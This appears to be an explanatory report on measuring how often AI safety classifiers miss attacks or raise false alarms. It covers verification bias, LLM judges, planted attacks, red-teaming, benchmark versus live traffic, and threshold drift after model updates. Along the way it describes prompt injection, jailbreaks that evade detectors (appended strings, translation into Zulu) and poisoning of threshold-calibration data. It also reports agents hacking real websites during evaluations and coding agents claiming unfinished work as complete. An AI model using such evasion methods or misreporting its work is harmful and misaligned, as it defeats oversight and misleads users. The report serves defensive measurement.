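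| Possible psychosis or mania, ChatGPT | 1 in 10,000 messages | 15% |
| Scripted decisions, Claude | 1 in 6,000 conversations | 23% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent, ChatGPT | 1 in 2,000 messages | 48% |
| Distorted picture of reality, Claude | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 59% |

No real classifier would be equally accurate across these categories. A distorted picture of reality is much harder to define than a request for help with a pathogen, and the units differ from row to row. Still, a reviewer who trusts suicide alerts should not expect biology alerts to be right as often.

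The rate of dangerous-looking requests also depends on who uses the model. Red-teaming accounted for 86% of the 440 high-risk transcripts that did not come from Anthropic's own teams. If Anthropic had hired twice as many red-teamers, the rate would have risen sharply with no change in the number of people who meant harm. A model sold to security firms will also receive far more requests that look like hacking than one built into a homework app.

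AI agents, which browse the web and run software for their users, can be attacked without the user's knowledge. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will read and obey them. Anthropic lists prompt injection among the methods of opportunistic criminals. Its prevalence depends heavily on whether one counts pages or tasks. If one web page in 100,000 carried an injection and an agent read 50 random pages per task, it would encounter an injection in about one task in 2,000. But agents don't pick pages at random, and attackers have good reason to plant their text where agents will look. A survey of web pages could therefore badly underestimate how often agents encounter injections.

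Agents can also cause harm without any attacker. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000, involved hacking real websites. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, since people usually give agents tasks that differ from those in evaluations.

Base rates also change, sometimes quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, the company was seeing the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download much of the necessary software for free, in tools such as PentAGI. A base rate measured before such a tool appeared could soon be far too low.

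A classifier can also change the base rate. In the misuse described in Anthropic's September report, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only exception was one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), which involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says the cyber safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce what those models will do for an attacker. Some attackers may have given up, and others may have moved to less protected models, at Anthropic or elsewhere. But Fable 5 came out only in June, near the end of the period the report covers, and Anthropic can't report misuse it failed to detect.

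Deterring attackers lowers the classifier's predictive value, the share of its flags that are real attacks. Suppose each of the 100 attackers on the made-up service had sent one request, and visible blocking drives 80 of them away. The classifier catches 18 of the remaining 20 attacks and still raises 4,910 false alarms, so its predictive value falls from 1.8% to about 0.4%. The classifier looks worse by this measure, even though the service faces a fifth as many attacks. If the operator switched it off for that reason, the attackers might come back.

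Persistence, by contrast, increases the number of attacks. If each of the 20 attackers who stay sends ten versions of the same request, the service receives 200 attack exchanges, twice as many as before anyone left. The service can therefore block more attacks even with fewer attackers.

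## How can errors be measured when attacks are so rare?

An operator can count false alarms by having people read the flags. In the made-up service, a random sample of 500 of the 5,000 flags would contain about 9 attacks, enough to estimate the positive predictive value at roughly 1% to 3%. Reading all the flags also gives the false-positive rate almost exactly, because the number of benign exchanges is close to 10 million whether the classifier missed 10 attacks or 10,000.

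The detection rate is much harder to measure. It equals 90 ÷ (90 + misses), and the misses are among 9,995,000 exchanges that nobody has read. The classifier detects 90% of attacks if there are 10 misses, but only 8% if there are 1,000.

### Verification bias

If reviewers read only flagged exchanges, they will find only the attacks the classifier caught, and the detection rate they calculate will be 100% however many attacks got through. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines which patients get the definitive examination. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983.

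Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients scanned for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Cancers expected if all had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. The Begg–Greenes method corrects for this by taking the share of biopsies that found cancer in each group and applying it to every patient in that group. With this correction, the scan caught an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

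The method assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. An AI company that reads unflagged exchanges only after someone complains about them would break that assumption. The resulting bias is easy to overlook, and *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected figure depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected detection rate would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100% because none of the missed cases had been found. Finding one missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

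The problem is worse for the made-up service. Suppose reviewers read all 5,000 flagged exchanges and a random 10,000 of the unflagged ones. Only 10 of the 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges are missed attacks, so the sample has a 99% chance of containing none, which would give a corrected detection rate of 100%. If the reviewers find one, it counts as about 1,000 misses, and the corrected rate drops to 8%. No result of this audit would be close to the true rate of 90%.

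### What a clean sample rules out

A better way to report a sample with no attacks is to say how many misses are still possible. Statisticians use the rule of three, which says that if *n* randomly chosen cases contain no attacks, we can be 95% confident that the attack rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. If the attack rate were *p*, the chance of finding no attacks in *n* cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3.

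For a sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges, the upper limit on the share that are attacks is 0.03%. Across all 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges, that allows about 3,000 missed attacks. The classifier caught 90, so its detection rate could be as low as 90 ÷ 3,090, or 3%. Larger samples lower the limit on missed attacks, but slowly.

| Unflagged exchanges read, with no attack found | Misses still possible | Lowest possible detection rate |
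|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 3,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | about 300 | 23% |
| 333,000 | about 90 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | about 30 | 75% |

At a minute per exchange, one reviewer would need nearly three years of full-time work to read 333,000 exchanges. Even if the reviewer found no misses, the operator could conclude only that the classifier probably catches at least half of all attacks. The largest sample, a million exchanges, would include one of the ten misses on average, so it would probably contain at least one. Finding one would raise the upper limit from about 30 misses to about 47.

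Measuring other rare events also takes a lot of data. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) tested ways of sampling websites to estimate how many have a given security flaw. Random sampling worked for both common and rare flaws, but the rare ones required far more data. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 test runs of a model typically show no failures. Measuring the failure rates of the two models it compares would take a few hundred thousand runs.

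These limits also assume that reviewers recognize every attack they read. People who see almost nothing but harmless text tend to overlook the rare exception, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If reviewers overlook half the attacks they read, the limit of 3,000 misses becomes 6,000. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment on possible remedies, including changing the number of positives among the items labelers get feedback on.

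### Reading more of the high-scoring exchanges

Random sampling ignores the scores the classifier has already assigned. An exchange that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be a missed attack than one that scored near zero, so it makes sense to read more of the exchanges near the threshold. To keep the estimate unbiased, the operator weights each attack found by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers read one in ten exchanges from a group, each attack they find there counts as ten.

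Suppose 95,000 of the unflagged exchanges scored just below the threshold and the other 9,900,000 scored lower. Reviewers can still read 10,000 in total, and they again find no attacks. The number of missed attacks consistent with this result now depends on which group those attacks are in.

| Share of missed attacks that are just below the threshold | 10,000 read at random | 5,000 read from each group | 9,500 read from the high-scoring group, 500 from the rest |
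|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,000 | 63 | 33 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 113 | 60 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 525 | 300 |
| None | 3,000 | 5,940 | 59,400 |

If 90% of the misses scored just below the threshold, the most lopsided plan raises the lowest possible detection rate from 3% to 73%, with no extra reading. If none did, the same plan's upper limit on misses is almost 20 times that of random sampling. The improvement depends entirely on an assumption about low-scoring attacks, which the audit hardly tests because reviewers read only 500 of the 9.9 million low-scoring exchanges. A single attack among those 500 would count as 19,800 attacks in the estimate. Splitting the reading equally between the two score ranges is a reasonable compromise, since at worst it doubles the limit from random sampling.

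Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a more refined version. The method divides cases into groups, gives each group a proportional share of the labels, and favors suspicious cases within each group. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, its average squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, favoring suspicious cases did slightly worse than random sampling without grouping, but better with it. The researchers warn that the gains can disappear if the scores are a very poor guide to where the errors are.

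Safety classifiers may well have this problem. The rarest errors in those experiments occurred in 0.44% of cases, about 4,400 times as often as misses in the made-up service. The digits also weren't designed to fool a classifier. People who design jailbreaks want low scores, and the most successful jailbreaks may score far below the threshold. An operator could instead select exchanges using a second classifier that works differently, in the hope that it will flag attacks the first one misses.

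### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A language model can read far more exchanges than a review team. An operator could use one as a judge to label all 10 million, which would remove the sampling problem, but the judge would make its own mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) correct for these mistakes in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

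Let *p* be the share of exchanges the judge flags, *t* its detection rate and *e* its false-positive rate. With *b* as the base rate, *p* = *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *e*. Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*p* − *e*) ÷ (*t* − *e*).

Suppose the judge catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign exchanges. In 10 million exchanges that include 100 attacks, it flags 90 attacks and 99,999 benign exchanges, so *p*, the share of exchanges flagged, is 1.00089%. The formula subtracts the 1% false positive rate from *p*, leaving 0.00089%, and divides the result by 89%, the difference between the judge's two rates. This gives 0.001%, which is the true attack rate of 1 in 100,000.

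That works only because the example uses the judge's exact error rates. A real operator has to estimate them from exchanges that people labeled, and a small mistake in estimating *e* ruins the result.

| Estimate of the judge's false-positive rate | Corrected base rate | Implied attacks in 10 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.113% | about 11,300 |
| 1.0% (the true value) | 0.001% | 100 |
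| 1.1% | −0.111% | about −11,100 |

An error of 0.1 percentage point in the judge's estimated false positive rate shifts the estimated base rate by more than 100 times its true value. Errors of that size are normal, since the standard error of a 1% false positive rate is 0.1 percentage point when people label 10,000 benign exchanges to check the judge. To estimate the base rate to within half its true value, they would need to label about 1.9 billion benign exchanges, or 190 times the service's entire traffic.

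Published corrections have produced impossible figures too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often AI systems recommend items that aren't in a catalog. For one catalog, the estimate of how the judge handled such items was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of cases, which is the judge's estimated false-positive rate. An AI company that followed this rule could report that it had no attacks when it couldn't measure them.

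The correction is useful for common behaviors. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-labeled cases for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) measured failure rates of about 25% to 51% for four models on a biosecurity test, and the judge's mistakes added at most 1.5 points of uncertainty. That much uncertainty hardly matters when the rate is 25%, but it is 1,500 times a rate of 0.001%.

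Newer methods have the same problem. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit instead of estimating the rate. To account for the judge's errors, it changes the limit to *e* + (*t* − *e*) × limit. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the judge above would have to flag less than 1.00089% of exchanges to pass the test, but it would flag 1% even if there were no attacks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) places bounds on the judge's error rates while estimating the failure rate. The bounds would help here only if they fixed the false-positive rate to within about 0.001 percentage point.

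People can remove the judge's false alarms by reading everything it flags, much as Anthropic's staff did with part of what a model flagged in the 133 million contractor exchanges. The operator then has a minimum count of confirmed attacks, but still doesn't know how many the judge missed.

### Measuring rare behavior by models

Some misbehavior by AI models is common enough for a judge to measure in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. The judge found severe overselling, such as an agent claiming to have finished incomplete work, in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of sessions from Transluce, the research organization that ran the study. Transluce designed the judge's instructions to avoid false positives in severe cases. This matters more for the 0.1% rate, because one wrongly marked session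 in 1,000 could account for all of it.

For rarer failures, researchers have tried measuring the failure rate under conditions where failures are common and extrapolating to conditions where they are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* starts with a model that fails less often because it was trained on safe examples. It reverses the effect of that training in steps until failures are frequent enough to count, then uses the trend to estimate the starting model's failure rate. In one test the estimate came within a factor of about 2.5 of direct counts, though according to the paper, part of that accuracy was luck.

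*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk when a model receives many more queries. The forecast assumes that past queries are representative of future ones. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but it is less so for attackers, who change their methods when the old ones stop working. The paper also estimates how often a model fails, not the share of attacks that a classifier misses.

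### Planting test attacks

An operator who can't find enough real attacks can send test attacks through the live system. If the system flags 900 out of 1,000, the detection rate for attacks like these is between about 88% and 92%. The rarity of real attacks doesn't limit this measurement, because the operator decides how many test attacks to send and knows what each one is.

A detection rate measured with planted attacks applies only to attacks like them. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of crude attacks and 20% of skillful ones. If 80% of the test attacks are crude, the measured detection rate is 83%. If only 20% of real attacks are crude, the true rate is 36%. Anthropic reported that its first constitutional classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, blocking about 95% of those that would otherwise have worked. This is good evidence that the classifiers helped,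 but 95% is not an estimate of the share of real attacks they stop. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of attack would at least let readers apply their own guess about the mix.

Planted attacks also need to go through every step up to the final action. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined a food-ordering agent whose automated quality check reported no failures in 100 test conversations. People who read the same conversations found 23 defects. The language model behind the check often flagged possible problems, and in a larger set of 220 conversations it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. The notes had no effect because the part of the system that declared failures never used them. Testing the language model alone would have missed this. The Rogan–Gladen correction couldn't have helped either, because it can't estimate the true failure rate from a system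 that never reports a failure.

Staff can repeat the same planted attacks every week to check whether an update or a broken connection has weakened the system. The attacks don't need to resemble real ones closely for this purpose, as long as they stay the same.

### Red-teaming and bug bounties

Red-teamers adapt to the classifier, which a fixed set of planted attacks can't do. They can report their results as the number of weaknesses they find per thousand queries. If they find four in 200,000 queries, the discovery rate is 0.02 per thousand. This doesn't mean the classifier stops 99.998% of attacks, because many of the queries will be failed attempts on the way to the four that worked, and once someone has found a weakness, every later attack that uses it may succeed.

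The discovery rate is better understood as a measure of how much work an attacker has to do. It is most useful for comparing two systems that equally skilled teams attack under the same rules. Cunningham and colleagues compared systems this way, using the discovery rate and the shortest time anyone needed to find a weakness, and their final system did best on both. Over more than 1,700 hours, no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that reliably got detailed answers to all the forbidden questions.

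The rule of three would put the rate of such discoveries below about one per 570 hours of work. That bound treats all hours as equally productive, which they aren't. The hundredth hour of a skilled attacker who has learned how the system behaves may be more likely to produce a discovery than the first hours of a hundred beginners. The shortest time to a discovery depends on luck and on the number of participants, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who succeeds quickly.

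Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report, can attract people a company would never think to hire. A successful entry proves that a weakness exists and lets the company fix it. Anthropic says its first classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, and cites its bug bounty as evidence. A bounty with no winners is harder to interpret, because the prize may have been too small or the rules too narrow. Someone who plans to use a jailbreak or sell it elsewhere also has good reason not to report it. Publishing the prize, the number of active participants and the hours they spent makes the lack of winners easier to judge, but doesn't show what share of real attacks the classifier misses.

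### Incidents found later

Attacks that come to light through victims, the police or other companies are the only direct evidence of what a classifier missed in real use. If 20 attacks surfaced this way and the classifier had flagged 12 of them at the time, its detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%.

This calculation works only if the classifier flags attacks without blocking them. When it blocks, the attacks it catches do no damage and nobody reports them, so nearly all the incidents that surface will be misses. These incidents give a minimum number of misses but no detection rate. Even without blocking, the attacks that victims notice may be larger or cruder than the rest, and so easier to flag.

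Medical screening programs can count interval cancers, which appear between screenings, because most patients who become ill eventually see a doctor. Someone who got dangerous help from an AI model has no reason to come forward, and the harm may happen months later or never.

The number of known incidents also depends on when they are counted. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office concerns incidents during the company's own evaluations of its models. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, so a count at the end of June would have missed it. The company began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These incidents illustrate the delay in detection, though they were not attacks that a safety classifier had let through.

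## Do benchmark error rates hold on real traffic?

An operator who can't measure a classifier's errors on live traffic may have to rely on its scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of labeled test cases. Those scores can mislead because benchmarks usually contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic, and their benign prompts differ from what real users type.

### Scores that change with the share of attacks

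Many papers on safety classifiers report accuracy, precision (another name for positive predictive value) or F1. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate).

Suppose researchers test the made-up classifier on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, and its two error rates are the same as on the live service.

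| | Balanced benchmark | Live service |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.0491% | 0.0491% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.95% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but the live service has a far larger share of benign exchanges. Precision and F1 therefore fall sharply, while accuracy rises.

If a benchmark has equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, a reader can calculate the false-positive rate as the detection rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. A detector with 98% precision and 98% detection on such a benchmark has an F1 of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 2%. If its detection and false-positive rates stayed the same on traffic with one attack per 100,000 exchanges, only about one in 2,000 of its flags would be a real attack.

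Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of systems meant to detect when an AI agent has started following an attacker's instructions. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers then calculated how their own detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. That 2% attack rate is 2,000 times the rate in the made-up service.

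Balanced tests can also make comparisons misleading. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) tested models that detect intruders on industrial networks. On one dataset, F1 was about a quarter as high with the natural mix of traffic as on a balanced test. Balancing also changed which of two networks appeared harder to protect.

### Why the false-positive rate moves too

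The false-positive rate should carry over better, because it doesn't depend on the number of attacks. But it is an average over all benign cases, and a classifier flags some kinds far more often than others.

Suppose a classifier flags 5% of harmless biology questions and 0.01% of other harmless traffic. If biology makes up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is about 0.06%. If a university signs up and biology rises to 5%, the rate becomes 0.26%, more than four times as high, even though the classifier has not changed. Medical researchers call a similar problem the spectrum effect.

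Abbasi and colleagues tested this on the detector with 7.6% precision. They kept the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of benign sessions that were deliberately difficult. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

### A threshold set on curated prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested what happens when a threshold set on tidy benchmark prompts meets the messages of real users. They studied four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt:

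- MTK compares the prompt with stored benign and malicious examples at successive layers of the model.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which indicate how training on the prompt would change the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for internal signs associated with refusal.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states.

The researchers tested each detector on four open models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of jailbreaks. For comparison, they included a filter that uses only the text and flags improbable strings of words.

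The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users. The MTK detector flagged 11.6% of them on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. Because each threshold was based on only 200 prompts, chance alone could raise the rate above 5%, but the researchers estimated that it would explain rates only up to about 9%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model also exceeded 5%.

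One reason is that MTK and the probe had used other Dolly prompts as their examples of benign text. New Dolly prompts therefore received unusually low scores, and a threshold set on them was too low for prompts from other sources. Thresholds set on one collection of real-user prompts carried over better to the other, though not exactly.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate back to about 5%, but its average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of its apparent success had depended on a threshold that also flagged nearly a quarter of harmless prompts from real users.

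A 5% false-positive rate would still be far too high for most services, so the researchers repeated the test with a target of 1%. The table shows some of the better results, averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Detector and model | AUROC | Detection at 5% target | Detection at 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
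| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect, Vicuna | 0.930 | 52.9% | 26.8% |

No detector that read model internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average at the 1% target. The detector with the highest AUROC caught less than half as many attacks as the linear probe on the same model.

### How a detector can rank well and catch little

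Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of benign prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUROC is then 0.94, which looks excellent. But a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts will catch no attacks, while one that flags 6% will catch all of them.

Something close to this happened with a family of attacks called SAA, which adds a chosen string of text to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA, but it caught only 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With 500 benign test prompts, those two rates differ by 11 prompts. An operator with a slightly different sample of benign prompts could have reported almost any detection rate for SAA.

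The original SAA prompts all contained the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also built a version with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of those. When the researchers removed the added text, it caught 93.5%, so the added text had hidden most of the requests from the detector.

By contrast, the text-only filter's average AUROC was below 0.6 on all four models, not much better than guessing, but at the 1% target it caught every SAA attack on three of them. Someone choosing a detector by average AUROC would have rejected this filter, even though it covered this gap best.

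Adding examples of the missed attack can improve its detection, but sometimes reduces detection of other attacks. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

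The published MTK results may also reflect a lucky random seed. The developers' code fixes the seed, which determines which examples the detector uses, among other things. Compared with runs on seeds 0 to 49, the published seed gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues reach no conclusion about why the developers chose the published seed, but they recommend reporting results over several draws.

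These detection rates are for attack prompts, whether or not the prompts produced anything dangerous. When the researchers checked 40 completions that an automated judge had labeled harmful, only 3 met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them. A detector that misses many attack prompts might therefore miss far fewer harmful answers if the prompts it misses tend to be the ones that don't work, but the study doesn't establish whether they do.

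The results are not reliable estimates for commercial classifiers. The four models are small and old, several detectors are adaptations of the originals, and the linear probe had only 1,600 training prompts. But the attackers used published jailbreaks and didn't try to evade the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably have done better.

### When real traffic was easier than the test set

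A classifier can also refuse a smaller share of production traffic than of a benchmark. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with its prompt, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. It refused 0.038% of production traffic. Across 10 million exchanges, that would mean 3,800 refusals instead of the expected 10,000.

The older system, which scored prompts and replies separately, had the same 0.1% target on WildChat but refused 0.073% of production traffic. The two systems' refusal rates in production differed almost twofold.

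These are flag rates, so they include any real attacks. WildChat came from an unfiltered public chatbot, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 of its prompts. WildChat's users may simply have asked more questions that resemble requests for help with weapons than Anthropic's customers do. The published comparison doesn't establish why the flag rates differ.

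A lower refusal rate than planned is good for users, but it also means the threshold for refusing was higher than it had to be. If Anthropic had been willing to refuse 0.1% of production traffic, it could have lowered the threshold and perhaps caught more attacks.

The contrast with MTK suggests that real conversations, even from another service, are better for setting a threshold than curated instructions. But the two studies used different classifiers for different harms, and one comparison from one company can't show how large the error usually is.

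### Changes after launch

A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong when the developer updates the model. Probes are particularly at risk because an update changes the internal states they read. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on one version of an open model and set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the same probes and threshold to another version of the model.

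In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled. In one it fell by more than half, and in the other seven it stayed between those limits.

| Update | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | fell by about 94% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

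Users would have complained after the first update. After the second, the probe would have seemed to work better than ever while missing nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts. AUROC barely changed in either case because most harmful prompts still scored higher than most benign ones, but the scores as a whole had shifted while the threshold stayed the same.

Eight of the ten increases came from the first half of the study, in which most updates turned a raw base model into a chat model. A company is unlikely to make such a large change to a model that a working safeguard depends on. In the second half, which mostly covered updates between chat models, the rate stayed within a factor of two in six of nine comparisons. The halves also used different data and prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference. Shire and Kim make no claim about any deployed system.

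To correct the false-positive rate after the first-half updates, the researchers ran stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. This returned the rate to within about 2% of its target and needed no new labels, but the stored prompts had to be trustworthy. If an attacker slipped ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a stored set of 1,000, those ten became the 1% that the threshold was set to flag. The threshold then rose above every benign prompt, and the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful ones.

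Attackers also change. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it weekly on its own labels, without further human labeling, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

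That decay is specific to the study's period and method. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates on one website, which the researchers sampled according to user votes. They also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. Self-training worked because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. The researchers expected it to fail against an entirely new technique, since a detector that misses an attack will label it benign and then train on that wrong label.

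They therefore built a second system that replaces the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with other known harmful requests and checks whether a model still complies. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it found some unfamiliar attacks that the self-trained detector missed.

Developers now retrain classifiers in production too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that its operator updated in rounds as six new threats appeared. The test sets came from real traffic, with a few benign cases added where there weren't enough. But the results are F1 scores, which don't show how many harmless requests each new version would block.

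### What over-refusal tests measure

Some benchmarks are designed to provoke false alarms with prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, such as a request to count the words in a sentence about making a bomb. *ORFuzz* (2025) describes two widely used sets. XSTest has 250 benign prompts and 200 toxic ones, all written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000 benign prompts and 600 toxic ones.

OR-Bench relies on language models to decide which of its prompts are benign. According to *aiXamine* (2025), one model writes toxic prompts, then rewrites each into five safe ones that models are likely to refuse. Three other models vote on whether each rewrite is safe. If they reject it, another model answers it, and the prompt still goes into the set if the judges consider the answer safe.

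No service receives a random sample of such prompts. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared jailbreak guardrails, and the highest false-positive rate was 8.3% on ordinary instructions and 22.1% on OR-Bench, each from a different guardrail. To estimate a rate for real traffic from the OR-Bench figure, an operator would need to know what share of its benign requests resemble OR-Bench and how often the guardrail flags the rest. In the earlier biology example, the classifier flagged 5% of one difficult group but 0.06% of benign traffic overall.

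Over-refusal tests are better suited to comparing versions of a system. *OR-Bench* (2024) found that Llama 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than earlier versions, which matched the developer's own report. In Shire and Kim's study of model updates, a mid-depth probe flagged 5.3% of safe XSTest prompts on the Mistral base model and 48.0% after the update to the chat model. A developer running that test after the update would have noticed the increase.

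Even a real improvement on such a test may not carry over to other prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied prompt-injection detectors, one of which had an F1 score above 0.98 but flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Training on additional tricky but harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had curated the same way, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim emphasize that both sets were stress tests and that neither provides an estimate of the false-positive rate in deployment.

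### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

A benchmark is more useful when it measures how many attacks a classifier catches while flagging a fixed, small share of benign traffic, so that classifiers are compared at the same level of disruption to harmless users. AUROC also includes performance at false-positive rates of 30% or 60%, at which nobody would run a service.

The change can alter conclusions about a whole group of methods. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared jailbreak detectors for models that accept images. At a false-positive rate of 1%, most existing methods had very low detection rates, often close to zero.

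A detector's threshold has to be set on different benign cases from those used to test it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how well detectors catch prompt injections at a 1% false-positive rate, but it sets the threshold on the same benign outputs it evaluates. The researchers acknowledge that this favors the detectors, since an operator must choose a threshold before seeing the traffic. Reporting the false-positive rate on fresh traffic would show whether it differs from 1%.

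Detection rates also need to be reported separately for each type of attack. When its threshold was set to give a 5% false-positive rate on real-user prompts, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.3% of jailbreaks collected from the internet but only 3.4% of requests translated into Zulu. Its 57.0% average is far from both rates, and an attacker who discovered the gap could exploit it with a translation tool.

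A 1% false-positive rate is common in research but still high for a large service. On the made-up service, it would cause about 100,000 false alarms, and the 0.1% that Piet and colleagues used would cause 10,000. Checking a rate as low as 0.1% takes far more than 500 benign prompts, because a classifier with that rate would flag one or none of the 500.

When attacks are much rarer than flags, an operator can use the flag rate in its own logs to estimate the false positive rate without labeling any exchanges. At a flag rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 100,000 exchanges would yield about 100 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. Outside researchers rarely have such logs and may have to use public conversations, whose flag rate was 1.4 to 2.6 times the production rate in Anthropic's two comparisons.

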